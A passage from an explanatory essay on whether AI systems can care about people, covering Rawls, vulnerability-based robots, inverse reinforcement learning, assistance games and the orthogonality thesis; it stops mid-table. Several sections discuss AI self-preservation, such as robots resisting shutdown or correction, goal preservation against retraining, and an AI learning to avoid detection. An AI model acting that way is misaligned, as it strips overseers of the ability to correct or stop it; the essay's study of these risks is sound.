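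The hardest part of their case is the idea of acting *from* principles, because a citizen who obeys them only while it benefits her is also acting in accordance with them. In their reading, Rawls objected to that citizen mainly because she would defect as soon as the balance of power shifted, and much less because of how she felt about the principles. A machine that kept to the principles even when it could gain by breaking them would therefore have what Rawls was looking for. Unlike a human citizen's life, the machine's situation can be rerun, so researchers could test for this by putting it in the majority in a vote, then in the minority, and checking whether it still supported the same rules.

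Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that the second power, the capacity for a conception of the good, doesn't require feelings either. It may seem to need them more than the first power does, since it is hard to see what could be good for something that feels nothing. Their example is an artist who is devoted to the work and doesn't care about being happy, and so has a conception of the good that isn't about feelings. Rawls also expected people to have attachments to each other, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think a stable disposition to weigh other people's flourishing for its own sake could play the role that sentiment plays in humans. They don't think any current system has the two powers, and they expect that designers would have to build them in deliberately.

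Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's argument depends heavily on reliability, but one of their examples suggests that reliability isn't enough. They list several mechanisms that might play the role of human motivation, including software that monitors a system and intercepts any action that breaks the rules. But if a guard stops a thief every time he reaches for a wallet, the thief reliably steals nothing and still isn't honest. Similarly, the software would secure moral performance without moral competence. They also suggest looking inside a model to see whether the principles are causing its decisions, which seems a much better test.

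Even if the argument worked, a machine might count as a person on Rawls's account while Véliz was still right about what moral agency involves. Rawls designed his account to avoid taking sides in disputes about the mind, so that citizens with very different beliefs could all accept it.

Railton's main example of norms without feelings is institutions such as governments, companies and universities. They have goals of their own, make contracts, hold themselves to standards and police each other's compliance, though none of them has a unified consciousness or any emotions. Railton suggests that if we can live on agreed terms with a company, we might do so with an artificial agent.

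Semler points out that companies differ from AI systems in containing conscious people. A company may well decide not to poison a river because someone in the meeting was bothered by the idea. Railton himself says that living with corporate agents has required countervailing institutions, and that this is still a work in progress. So the analogy gives some support to the idea that an agent without feelings can keep agreements when others can hold it to them, but much less to the idea that such an agent would care about anyone.

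### Something to lose

Even if a machine can have motives without feelings, those motives need a source. The vulnerability claim is that concern for others has to grow out of concern for oneself, which begins with homeostasis, the process by which living things keep conditions such as temperature, water and blood sugar within the range they need to survive. A thermostat regulates a room in a similar way, but it is unaffected if the room freezes, whereas an animal dies if it fails to regulate its own condition.

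Engineers can give a machine a simple version of this. Suppose $h_i$ is the current level of some internal quantity, such as battery charge or motor temperature, and $h_i^*$ is the level it ought to have. The machine's total "drive" could then be

$$D = \sum_i (h_i - h_i^*)^2,$$

and it earns reward for whatever brings $D$ down. Charging is rewarding when the battery is low and pointless when it is full, so what is good for the machine depends on the state it is in.

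The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots along these lines in 2019. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they think today's robots don't need feelings because humans maintain them. Their robot would have a soft body full of sensors, so it could detect a cut in its "skin" and start repairing it. Signals that something inside needed attention would be the robot's equivalent of feelings. Man and Damasio expect it to discover basic goals and values for itself, whereas other robots get theirs from designers.

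So far this robot looks after only itself. The step to other people relies on a distinction between two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy means correctly representing what someone else is feeling. Affective empathy means that their distress changes one's own state and so gives one a motive to do something about it. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing antisocial robots*, complain that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on the cognitive kind, along with suitable displays of sympathy. Human sociopaths can manage both of these, so they fear that this work will produce sociopathic machines. The argument can be put like this:

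1. Cognitive empathy alone gives no motive to help, as sociopaths show.
2. Affective empathy supplies the motive, because another's distress makes one's own condition worse.
3. A system's condition can get worse, from its own point of view, only if there is some condition it needs to maintain.
4. So a machine that is to care about others must first be vulnerable itself.

The first premise is hard to deny, but the conclusion follows only if affective empathy is the only way to supply the motive. Railton's system appears to be a counterexample, because it gives weight to other people's goals directly, without first making their distress a problem for itself. Supporters of the vulnerability claim could say that this weight is arbitrary and that later training could easily change it. This may be true, but later training could also change how strongly a robot responds to other people's distress.

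Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, quotes Damasio as saying that an empathic AI must plan as if harm to others were happening to itself. In Man and Damasio's 2019 scheme, for which Damasio now has a US patent, the system treats certain internal variables as its "health". Undesired actions destabilize these variables, and good actions stabilize them. But someone has to decide which actions are undesired. A robot could feel unwell after throwing out an heirloom only if its designers had already decided that throwing out heirlooms is bad, and nobody has managed to write a complete list of such actions.

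### From survival to care

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, try to derive care from vulnerability without such a list. They start with an agent that is part of the world it acts in, so events can damage its sensors, its motors and even its decision-making software. Some of its possible states are terminal, meaning that it can never act again and nobody resets it. To avoid these states for a long time, the agent should keep its options open.

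They measure options by "empowerment". In its standard form, the empowerment of an agent in state $s$ is

$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s),$$

where $A$ is the agent's action, $S'$ is the state that follows, and $I$ is the mutual information between them, which is roughly how much you could learn about the action by looking at the result. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might mix its actions. A robot that can reliably get to any one of eight rooms has three bits of empowerment, since $2^3 = 8$. If its battery is dead, it stays where it is whatever it tries, so it has none.

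Other agents matter to an agent because they can open up or close off its options. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that where agents depend on each other heavily enough, one that plans far ahead will do better by keeping the others capable than by restricting them. They also argue that a vulnerable agent has no sharp line between itself and everything else, because it doesn't fully control even its own body. It may therefore come to treat whatever reliably moves in step with it, including other agents, as part of itself and look after it.

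The argument about cooperation has the same weakness as Chai and Railton's social contract argument, since a robot that could manage alone would lose its reason to help. The argument about the self is more original, but it favours the wrong people, because the robot can most easily absorb into its sense of self those who are reliable and well coordinated with it. A newborn baby or a confused old man is neither, and eldercare is one of the uses Christov-Moore and colleagues have in mind. A robot could also make its owner more predictable by taking charge of his day, much as my hand is a dependable part of me largely because it does what I tell it.

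The experiments they cite don't settle this. In one simulation, an agent gave up some of its own freedom so that a "pet" could move about more, but only when the pet's states were part of what the agent represented as its own concern. In another, simulated agents helped their partners only if their partners' needs also counted in their own drive. Sharing a dangerous world wasn't enough, even when the agents could observe each other's condition.

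### Kinder, or more self-protective?

A household robot might have only a few minutes of charge left when it hears its owner fall in the bathroom. A robot with nothing at stake will do whatever its designers prioritized. A robot that cares about its own survival has a reason to go to the charger first, and it will go to its owner instead only if it cares about the owner more.

Having something at stake seems compatible with almost any attitude to others. Tigers and psychopaths have bodies, homeostasis and a great deal to lose, and companies can go bankrupt, but this doesn't make any of them reliably kind. Whether a vulnerable machine was kind to others would therefore depend mostly on how its condition was tied to theirs.

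Man and Damasio more or less accept this. They admit that stories about robots often end badly for the humans, and they respond with two rules for robots: feel good, and feel empathy. They think a robot with real feelings would behave ethically if there were an "obligatory link" between its feelings and those of other people. Science News calls this a bit optimistic. Even a working link might not lead to help, because a robot that felt worse whenever it heard crying could turn down its microphone instead of relieving the person's distress.

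Shutdown is a more serious problem. Crable warns that threatening an AI with shutdown could just teach it to avoid detection. A machine designed to care about its own survival would face that threat whenever anyone could switch it off. Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that such an agent might resist shutdown or correction, but argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be even more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one might accept correction more readily because it shared our priorities. They also expect an agent that has learned what can't be undone to be wary of drastic gambles.

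But a stake in the world needn't be a stake in one's own survival. A machine could want the people in a house to be safe and not mind being replaced by a better machine. The point about caution may even work against them, because permanent shutdown is, for the robot, the clearest example of something that can't be undone. The owner could make shutdown much less frightening by keeping a backup and promising to restore it, but a robot that someone can always restore isn't mortal in the sense their theory requires.

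They could also argue that self-protection will emerge whether or not anyone designs it. Véliz discusses a well-known argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that AI systems will tend to protect themselves because doing so helps them achieve their other goals. For example, a robot can't fetch the shopping if someone has switched it off. But this robot has a reason to protect itself only when that helps get the shopping fetched, so it would have no reason to resist being switched off if a newer robot could fetch the shopping more reliably. A robot with survival as one of its basic goals would have a reason to resist even then.

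Success would also create a problem. *Artificial consciousness* reports a call for a moratorium until 2050 on research into conscious machines, because such machines might be able to suffer. If Man and Damasio's robot had feelings, its owner would have to consider its interests, just as it would have to consider the owner's, and switching it off might wrong it.

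## The view that human interests can be read from what people do

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building machines with no interests of their own. Human employees need an incentive because they want other things, but the only objective of Russell's robots would be to satisfy people's preferences. The robots would learn these preferences mainly by watching what people do, and they wouldn't need a childhood or a body that can suffer.

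### The case for watching

In what Russell calls the "standard model" of AI, people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. This works for chess, where the rules define winning. In other settings, people leave things out of the objective, and a more capable machine is better at exploiting the omissions. Russell's example is the software that selects social media content, typically to get clicks. He argues that it learns to make users' clicking more predictable, when it should be adjusting its recommendations to suit those users.

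People can't write out everything they care about, as the refrigerator formula showed, but they still step round the cat and keep the bleach away from the food. Their behaviour carries information that they would never think to put into words, and they produce more of it all day without extra effort. Russell builds on this with three principles:

1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
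2. At first, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

The second principle matters when a machine can still learn more about what people want. Acting on its average guess can then be a mistake, because it could do better by gathering more evidence first and avoiding anything irreversible in the meantime. A machine that could never learn more might as well act on that guess.

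Russell writes about preferences, so his machine would serve people's interests only as far as their preferences match them. That would still be better than serving whatever objective someone managed to write down.

### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each situation, and a machine tries to learn behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an agent's observed behaviour and infers the reward function that would best explain it. Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms for solving it.

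A robot that only copies what its owner does will fail when circumstances change. If the owner always takes the same route to the kettle, a robot that has learned only that route will walk into a newly placed table. It could find another way round if it had also learned that the owner wants tea.

Suppose that a robot watches a woman called Alice, who always chooses the best action available to her. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward she can expect if she takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then carries on as usual. A reward function explains her behaviour if, in every situation,

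$$Q(s,a^*) \geq Q(s,a) \quad \text{for every alternative } a,$$

where $a^*$ is the action she actually takes. Unfortunately, a great many reward functions pass this test. One of them assigns zero to everything, since both sides are then zero and Alice's behaviour is as good as any other. Ng and Russell respond by choosing a reward function that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out the zero function, but it is a rule of thumb for picking among explanations, and later proofs show that the ambiguity goes well beyond such silly cases.

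### Cake and fruit

Real people don't always choose what they like best, and a method that assumed they did would break down the first time Alice contradicted herself. Most researchers therefore assume that people choose noisily, and are more likely to pick an option the better it is for them. The usual formula is

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta R(a'))}.$$

Here $P(a)$ is the probability that the person chooses option $a$, and $R(a)$ is the reward they get from it. The sum in the denominator runs over every available option $a'$, so that the probabilities add up to one. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come closer to choosing the best option every time.

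Suppose that Alice can have cake or fruit after lunch, and picks cake 73% of the time. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the denominator and leaves

$$\frac{P(\text{cake})}{P(\text{fruit})} = \exp\big(\beta\,[R(\text{cake}) - R(\text{fruit})]\big) = \frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 2.7.$$

The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so $\beta$ times the difference in reward is about 1. If the robot sets $\beta$ to 1, cake is worth 1 unit more to Alice than fruit. If it sets $\beta$ to 2, the difference is only half a unit. From the lunches alone, the robot can't work out whether Alice likes cake much more than fruit but chooses carelessly, or likes it only slightly more and chooses carefully.

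A robot usually has to start drawing conclusions long before it has seen enough choices to calculate a percentage. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) have the robot keep a probability for each possible reward function and update these as it watches. Suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that Alice prefers cake by 1 unit and that she prefers fruit by 1 unit. With $\beta = 1$, she would pick cake 73% of the time if she prefers cake and 27% of the time if she prefers fruit, so seeing her pick cake once raises the probability that she prefers it from 50% to 73%. Seeing her pick cake three times in a row raises it to 95%. If she had picked cake once and fruit once, the probability would be back at 50%.

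The same formula covers longer plans if $R(a)$ stands for the total reward the person can expect after taking the action. A robot can then learn from both a person's walk across a room and their choice of dessert.

### Giving the robot a reason to learn

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two problems with a robot that observes people, infers their reward function and then acts on it. The first is that a robot that watches its owner in the morning will infer that coffee is rewarding and try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having it maximise the owner's reward, so that it makes coffee for the owner.

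The other problem is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts as if no robot were there. An owner who makes coffee efficiently while the robot watches teaches it very little. She would teach it more by explaining the steps, showing it where the spare beans are and letting it try, even if the first cup is bad.

Their solution is the assistance game, a model in which a machine tries to satisfy a human's preferences while uncertain what they are. The human and the robot act in the same world, and both receive the same reward,

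$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta),$$

where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the actions of the human and the robot, and $\theta$ stands for the human's preferences. The human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with only a probability distribution over it, but its payoff depends on the true value and not on its own estimate. It therefore has a reason to watch what the human does, since anything that improves the estimate will probably improve the payoff. It also has a reason to defer when the human corrects it, because the correction is evidence about $\theta$, and Russell extends this to letting itself be switched off.

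Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how this changes the human's behaviour with an example. A woman can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and each staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta = 0.49$, she very slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth only 1, but a robot that takes this as a sign that she values the two about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

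When a helpful robot is watching, people have reason to exaggerate, simplify and demonstrate, so a robot that treated their behaviour as direct evidence of their preferences would misread them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with simulated demonstrators guiding a robot around a grid. A demonstrator who went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there taught the robot little about anywhere else, and the robot learned much more from one who also visited the other good areas. The robot did best when it assumed the demonstrator was moderately reliable. It learned nothing if it assumed random behaviour, and it couldn't tell many different preferences apart if it assumed perfection.

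These results assume that the human and the robot can agree on a joint strategy in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit is infeasible in reality. The game also assumes that the robot is trying to maximise the human's reward. A robot that already has this aim has good reasons to learn and to defer, but the game doesn't explain how to give a machine the aim.

### Building houses together

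For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when the human had very few possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, scaled them up to a version of the building game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The human has a particular house in mind, and the assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan.

An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues got much better results by training a network to predict the goal and the human's next actions, then having the assistant plan with those predictions. When it worked with a simulated human, this assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human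 expert built about 3%.

Real players rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it responded to correction. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the player broke a single block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

The project also tested the noisy-choice formula. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of how people play. The model that approximated the formula was the worst at predicting people's next actions. It also built too quickly, completing 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. Models that learned from recordings of five people predicted actions much better but built too slowly. The assistant used in the human study was trained with a model that combined the two approaches, imitating people and planning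 ahead. People in this game were evidently not just noisy versions of a perfect builder, and a robot that assumed they were would have drawn the wrong conclusions from their mistakes.

Minecraft is also an unusually favourable setting, because the players whose games Laidlaw and colleagues recorded could see their goal as a transparent blueprint laid over the world. Few people have a blueprint of what they want from a household robot. Finding the best joint strategy in an assistance game is also intractable in general, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) calls it an open problem to design algorithms that provably play these games optimally. It proposes learning rules for a subclass called communication games.

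### The unbroken vase

In an assistance game, the robot needs to watch a human act, but often nobody is doing anything when it arrives. It can still infer from unbroken vases that people have been careful, and Shah and colleagues turned this inference into an algorithm. Their algorithm is the most direct technical way to respect an interest that nobody has stated.

The strength of the inference depends on how easily a careless person would have broken something. Suppose someone who didn't care about a vase would have a 10% chance of knocking it over each time they crossed the room. The vase would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten crossings, so finding it intact is modest evidence that they cared. It would have about a 0.5% chance of surviving fifty, so finding it intact then is very strong evidence.

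Shah and colleagues' algorithm makes this kind of calculation for a whole room. It describes each state of the room with a list of features, such as the number of broken vases and whether Alice is standing on a carpet. Her reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the robot has to find the weights, $\theta$. It does this roughly as follows:

1. Start with a guess at the weights.
2. Use the noisy-choice model to work out how someone with those weights would probably have moved about the room over the last $T$ steps.
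3. Add up the probabilities of all the histories that would have left the room in its present state, $s_0$.
4. Adjust the weights so that this total goes up, and repeat.

In symbols, the algorithm looks for the $\theta$ that maximises

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta),$$

along with a mild initial assumption that the weights are small. The robot then adds the inferred reward to the reward for whatever task Alice has given it. If she has told it to go to the purple door, it goes there but walks round the vase.

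Shah and colleagues compared this robot with three simpler ones in small grid worlds. One pursued only the stated task. Another also had a penalty for any change to the room's features. A third had a penalty for actions that made previously reachable states unreachable, such as those in which the vase is intact.

| Test | What the robot should do | Task only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Shah and colleagues |
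|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Walk round it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Toy train | Leave the moving train unbroken | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apples | Go on harvesting, with no instructions | No | No | No | Yes |
| Batteries, easy | Keep the train running, as instructed | Yes | If the penalty is small | If the penalty is small | Yes |
| Batteries, hard | Keep the train running, with no instruction to | No | No | No | Yes |
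| Distant vase | Walk round a vase Alice never went near | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The robot with a penalty for change broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays in one place. The apple and battery tests show that a room can also contain evidence of what people want done. The algorithm inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice had been harvesting, and the robot continued the harvest. In the battery test, one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running. The algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, so the robot used the last battery to keep it going, although both penalties discouraged using it. The algorithm also inferred that she disliked batteries, because nothing in the room distinguished this from her wanting the train to run.

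The robot broke the distant vase only when it knew where Alice had started. When Shah and colleagues withheld her starting point, the robot considered routes that would have taken her past the vase, and it avoided the vase. The robot behaved better when it knew less about Alice's history, but only because it assumed she could have had chances to break the vase, when in fact she had none.

The algorithm also has to assume how long Alice has been acting in the room. It learned little if it assumed too short a time. If it assumed too long a time, it still learned what to avoid but got worse at learning what to do, because someone who had picked only two apples in a hundred steps would seem not to want apples very much.

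Shah and colleagues list several limits. They gave the algorithm hand-written features and a complete account of how its world worked, which no household robot has. They also doubt whether a robot should act on the tasks it infers, since it might harvest apples when Alice has asked for something else. And the algorithm would never infer preferences that are satisfied without anyone's effort. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, for example, but they don't maintain it as they maintain a room.

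*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) addressed part of the first limit. Its method learns its own features and how to run events backwards, so it no longer has to consider every possible history. In a physics simulator, it could reproduce a particular skill after seeing a single moment of an expert performance. This is an advance on grid worlds, though a moment from an expert performance reveals much more about its purpose than the state of most kitchens reveals about the interests of the people who use them.

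### Tidying up after real people

The recent work most similar to the vase experiment is on robots that learn to tidy a home from the way it is already arranged. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, asked 72 people to arrange household objects in pictured fridges, cabinets and other furniture, six times each. A model then received five of a person's arrangements and part of the sixth, and had to put the remaining objects where that person had put them. The best method used a 2023 version of GPT-4 to summarise the person's habits, and chose the right surface 59% of the time. The methods that didn't use a language model did so 23% to 37% of the time.

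People were less consistent than the invented users in earlier tests. One person put the peanut butter on different shelves at different times, but mostly wanted it near the bread. The 59% figure therefore understates the success, because some placements counted as wrong would have been acceptable. When 108 online raters compared the arrangements, they tolerated most of the variation. For one type of furniture, though, 27% of them thought that none of the models had matched the person's preferences, and some of these raters wrote that they couldn't tell what the preferences were. Accidents, such as a coffee mug that somebody had left in the fridge, could also cause errors in the best method.

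A home robot also has to recognise when to leave an object alone. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) adds this option to the task. Their combination of a language model and a small model trained separately for each user reached 61% on the original test. On a new test that included objects the user would not have put anywhere, the language-model method recognised 22% of those objects and the small model recognised 56%. The language model was better at placing the other objects, at 30% to 17%.

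So the language model's general knowledge seems to have helped it much more with deciding what to do than with deciding what not to do. This is worrying, since Shah and colleagues designed their method mainly to learn what not to do. But the evidence is limited. The new test used users invented by another language model, and it tested Llama 3.3, which is now well behind the best systems. Also, an object that doesn't belong in an arrangement isn't quite the same as one that its owner would hate to lose.

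### Language models as a guide to what people care about

Language models may help most with the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found. *From Weights to Words* (2026) points out that two options can differ in thousands of ways at once, so a choice between them is consistent with a huge number of preferences. Someone who picks the blue mug may like blue, want a bigger handle, or have found the other mug dirty. The paper also found that language models reliably give reasonable explanations when asked to explain a choice in words. They are trained on so much writing about people that they can identify which explanations are likely.

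*Masked IRL* (2025) applies a similar idea to robots. A person demonstrates a task and describes what they want, and a language model uses the description to pick out which features of the scene matter. The robot can then ignore the rest when it infers the reward. If the description is ambiguous, the demonstration can help clarify it.

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that monitors a person's screen and, instead of using a reward function, writes statements about that person in plain English, each with a level of confidence. After processing a wedding invitation, it might infer with certainty that the user has been invited and with 40% confidence that they need a suit. An assistant built on the system found Shaikh a place to rent one within budget. Eighteen people checked what the system had inferred from their email.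 They judged about 76% of the statements accurate, including all of those given the highest confidence. Five other people used the assistant for five days, and two of them asked to keep it.

This is much closer to Russell's vision than a grid world is, and the link between confidence and accuracy is what a cautious machine would need. However, many of the statements describe what someone is doing or planning, which is easier to infer from a screen than what is good for them. Participants also found some statements too candid.

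### Learning the rules of the house

A household has rules as well as individual preferences, and in principle a newcomer can infer the rules in the same way. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), each simulated agent assumes that the others know the rules and plan their actions to follow them. If everyone takes the long way round a patch of grass, the agent judges a rule against walking on it more probable. Assuming that the others know the rules makes the problem much simpler, because the agent doesn't have to work out what each of them believes the rules to be.

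Language models are not yet good at this. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts them in simulated places such as a café or a clothing shop, where the other customers follow a hidden rule. The rule might forbid using a certain door or require people to queue in a zigzag. Anyone who breaks it gets a red cross that everyone can see. The model has 200 steps to work out the rule, and then has to complete new tasks without breaking it. Li and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the best succeeded 55.3% of the time.

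The models sometimes changed their behaviour after receiving a red cross themselves, but they learned very little from other people's red crosses or from watching people comply. This fits Heyes's suspicion that learners pick up norms largely from how others react to what they do. An intact vase is evidence only of other people's compliance, so a robot with the same weakness might learn to be careful only after it had broken one.

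Li and colleagues made their rules arbitrary so that models couldn't infer them from their training text. Most models have already learned from such text that people dislike broken vases, so they would need to observe a household only to learn what is unusual about it. Extra training helped somewhat when it taught models to predict which actions the rule permitted, for themselves and for others, but it did little to improve how they learned from other people's behaviour.

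## The view that understanding human values is the easier half

If a robot could work out every rule and preference in a household just by watching, many AI safety researchers would say its designers had finished the easier half of the job. The harder half would be giving the robot the goal of respecting those rules and preferences.

### Rewarding machines for human happiness

One early proposal addressed both halves together. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued against controlling robots with laws like Asimov's, because laws are ambiguous and he worried that a superintelligent machine would look for loopholes. He wanted machines to love people instead. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire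 this learned ability into more intelligent machines as their source of reward, so that these machines learned to do whatever made people happy.

Hibbard saw some of the dangers, such as that a machine maximising average happiness could kill unhappy people. If the only two people in the world scored 8 and 2 for happiness, killing the unhappy one would raise the average from 5 to 8. His model was instead a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it. Like Russell, he also thought it would be dangerous to give machines any interests of their own.

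Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, asked whether such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky cared more about dramatic effect than truth. Hibbard thought a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, and certainly wouldn't be fooled by a smiley face.

Yudkowsky replied that the machine could easily tell a smiley face from a smiling woman, since they look different. The hard part is deciding whether the difference matters, and the training examples may not settle that. Suppose each picture has only four pixels, each black or white. There are $2^4 = 16$ possible pictures, and $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ ways to sort them into smiles and other things. Even after someone has labelled eight of the pictures, there are $2^8 = 256$ ways to sort the rest, all consistent with the labels.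 With real photographs the numbers are far larger. A learner handles this by favouring some ways of sorting over others, but it may not favour the one its teachers had in mind.

People find the right answer obvious because they bring their own values to the question. New technology can also raise cases that no earlier example covers. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece wouldn't teach a machine whether doctors may switch off life support for a patient with severe brain damage, because the Greeks had no life support.

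A perfect concept of a smile wouldn't be enough either, since a machine could produce real smiles by paralysing people's faces. While the machine was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing people, so its designers might not notice the problem until it was powerful enough to use other methods.

The smiley-face example is dated in one respect, because today's language models can distinguish a drawing of a face from a happy person. But this helps Hibbard's plan less than it seems to, because the engineers take the concept of happiness from the simple machines and hard-wire it into the intelligent ones. An intelligent machine might come to understand happiness much better than the simple machines did and still be rewarded according to their concept of it.

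### The genie that understands the wish

AI safety researchers worry about an AI system that understands a request perfectly but doesn't have the goal of doing what the person meant. This differs from the problem in fairy tales, where genies grant wishes badly because they are stupid or malicious.

A machine can understand human values without acting on them, because it follows an instruction only if it already has some goal that makes it do so. This is a problem for the argument that a machine too stupid to understand "be good to people" would be too stupid to do much harm, and one clever enough to understand could just be told to do it. Suppose a robot's goal is to keep expired food out of the cupboards. It knows that the owner chose this goal to avoid food poisoning, forgot about the jam that a dead parent made, and will be miserable when the jar is gone. It throws the jar out anyway,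 because it understands what the owner meant but has no goal of acting on it.

If designers told a machine to adopt good values once it was clever enough to understand them, they would still have to specify "good values" in terms it could use at the start, and a mistake there could send it towards something else. The machine may also have a reason to resist later corrections. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if its future self still has them. A robot that wants expired food out of the cupboards can predict that it would leave the jam there if someone made it care about the owner's feelings, which is a bad result by its present goal. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent whose final goal is to become compassionate, but somebody would have to give it that goal.

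The argument also gives a reason to expect understanding to come more easily than good goals. Wrong beliefs tend to spoil a machine's plans, so learning corrects them whatever the machine is trying to do. A robot that wrongly believes the jar is plastic, for example, will find out when it drops the jar. But if the robot gives the owner's grief no weight, its plans will still work and its predictions will still hold, so someone else has to notice the mistake.

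This is a strong argument against fixing a machine's goal before it learns about the world. It applies less directly to language models, which have learned a lot about human values before developers start to shape their behaviour.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The genie is an example of what the orthogonality thesis allows. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, and holds that an agent could in principle sit at more or less any point on it. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A final goal is one that the agent pursues for its own sake. The thesis has a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that urgently wanted to become less intelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

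This is a claim about which agents are possible. It doesn't imply that an AI's goals will be random, that most AIs will be dangerous, or that designers could easily give a machine whatever goal they liked. Bostrom says that even someone who knew how to build a superintelligence might find it hard to give it a goal that respects humans. He also thinks people could often predict an AI's goals, for example from what competent designers were trying to achieve. An AI made by copying a person's brain in detail might inherit that person's motives.

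The thesis fits Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire, but it doesn't depend on it. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them will want to act on them, a machine could be brilliant at planning and lack the ability to grasp them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Bostrom can accept Parfit's judgment that this is irrational, because the man could still be very good at getting what he wants.

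Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence makes the thesis easy to defend but limits what it can show. The thesis refutes the view that a superintelligence would have to be good, but leaves open whether the systems people build will tend to be good. Railton could therefore accept it and still hold that ethics and intelligence usually develop together.

Bostrom also makes a claim that bears more directly on the systems people are likely to build. He says it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on an island, than one with human-like values. This was more plausible in 2012 than it is now. A system that learns from a huge amount of human writing picks up a lot of human-like behaviour from the start, and making it care only about counting sand would probably take some effort.

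### LeCun's separate objectives

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and now chairs AMI Labs, is much more optimistic than Bostrom. But the systems he wants to build separate knowledge from goals unusually clearly. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, describes a machine that plans by imagining sequences of actions. Its world model predicts the outcome of each sequence. A "task objective" measures how well the outcome accomplishes the task, while "guardrail objectives" penalise unsafe states along the way. The machine then searches for the best sequence. One way to write this is

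$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \; C_{\text{task}}(s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{\text{guard}}(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $s_t$ is the predicted state of the world, and $f$ is the world model. $C_{\text{task}}$ and $C_{\text{guard}}$ are costs, which the machine tries to keep low. The world model appears only in the second part of the formula, where it predicts what will happen, and the costs measure how bad that would be.

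Suppose a robot of this kind is tidying the kitchen. It predicts that leaving the jar will cost 2 in clutter and cause the owner no distress. Throwing it out will cost nothing in clutter but cause 5 units of distress. The total cost of each plan is

$$\text{clutter} + w \times \text{distress},$$

where the designer chooses the weight $w$.

| Weight on distress | Cost of leaving the jar | Cost of throwing it out | What the robot does |
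|---|---|---|---|
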